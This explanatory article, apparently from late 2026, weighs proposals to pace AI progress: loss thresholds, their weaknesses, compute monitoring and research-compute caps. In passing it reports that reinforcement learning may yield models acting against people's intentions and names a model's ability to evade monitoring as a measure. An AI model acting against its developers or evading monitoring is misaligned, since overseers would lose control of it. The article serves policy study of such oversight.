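Any limit on the pace needs a way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text during pre-training. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, averaged geometrically over many tokens, then

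loss = −ln p

Perplexity is 1/p, so it falls as the loss falls. A loss of 0.99 means an average probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives roughly those values for GPT-3.5 and one of OpenAI's latest models on a set of the company's own source code, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. When OpenAI's staff switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

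Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. They would then set the next limit. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he thinks AI could produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, faster than safety research can keep up. Altman supports the idea, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a starting date. Altman has also said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

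Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he found three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training in which a model practises tasks and an automatic system rewards good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, according to 凤凰网. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model first.

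Developers could also change their training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit covers only pre-training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as navies turned to building cruisers in the 1920s after a treaty limited battleships. He thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

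Pachocki had already conceded some of these weaknesses, and others see them too. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI figures that show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A METR employee quoted there, speaking personally, still considers loss a much better guide than training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss is useful as one of several measures, but it is unsafe to rely on alone because it missed the large improvement between those two models.

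### Small training runs and research limits

Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a slowdown by counting chips. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls it very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, one such proposal, would publish better algorithms, assuming that monitors could watch every group of chips big enough to exploit them. If much smaller groups are enough, a secret project becomes easier, and another commenter concludes that a pause could not last as long.

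The problem gets worse as algorithms improve. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, regulators will have to cut their threshold to a sixth of its previous level every year, and they will soon be monitoring ordinary businesses and universities.

Vladimir Nesov replies on the same page that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, not all of them, and that the largest may have used more compute. If a dangerous ability first took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods have since made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to reproduce it. Nesov's figures are guesses, but they show that a compute threshold can still delay developers if it is low enough and regulators keep adjusting it.

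A stronger reply is that regulators can also limit research, which takes many chips even when the final training run is small. Tadepalli argues that extra research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, so he favours rules that restrict research compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how such a rule could work. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check them. The company would then move chips from capability research to customers and safety work. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of chip use, and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by about a year. They think this is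 too little on its own and are not confident in the details.

Companies could cheat by hiding chips or by calling capability research something else. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are hard to classify, such as safety research that also makes a model more useful. However, some information about compute use is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

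The cut from 64 to 19 per cent would slow research by less than its size suggests. In Greenblatt's formula, where compute has an exponent of 0.45, software progress would fall to about 58 per cent of its previous pace if labour stayed the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would fall to 48 per cent.

The cap would also weaken as a company bought more chips. Once its total compute had grown about 3.4-fold, 19 per cent of the new total would equal 64 per cent of the old one. That would take about ten and a half months if compute quadrupled every year, 16 months if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and 27 months if it grew 1.7-fold a year, the rate the IEA's electricity forecast implies. Limits on research would therefore last longer during a shortage, when customers would also be waiting to pay for the chips that researchers gave up.
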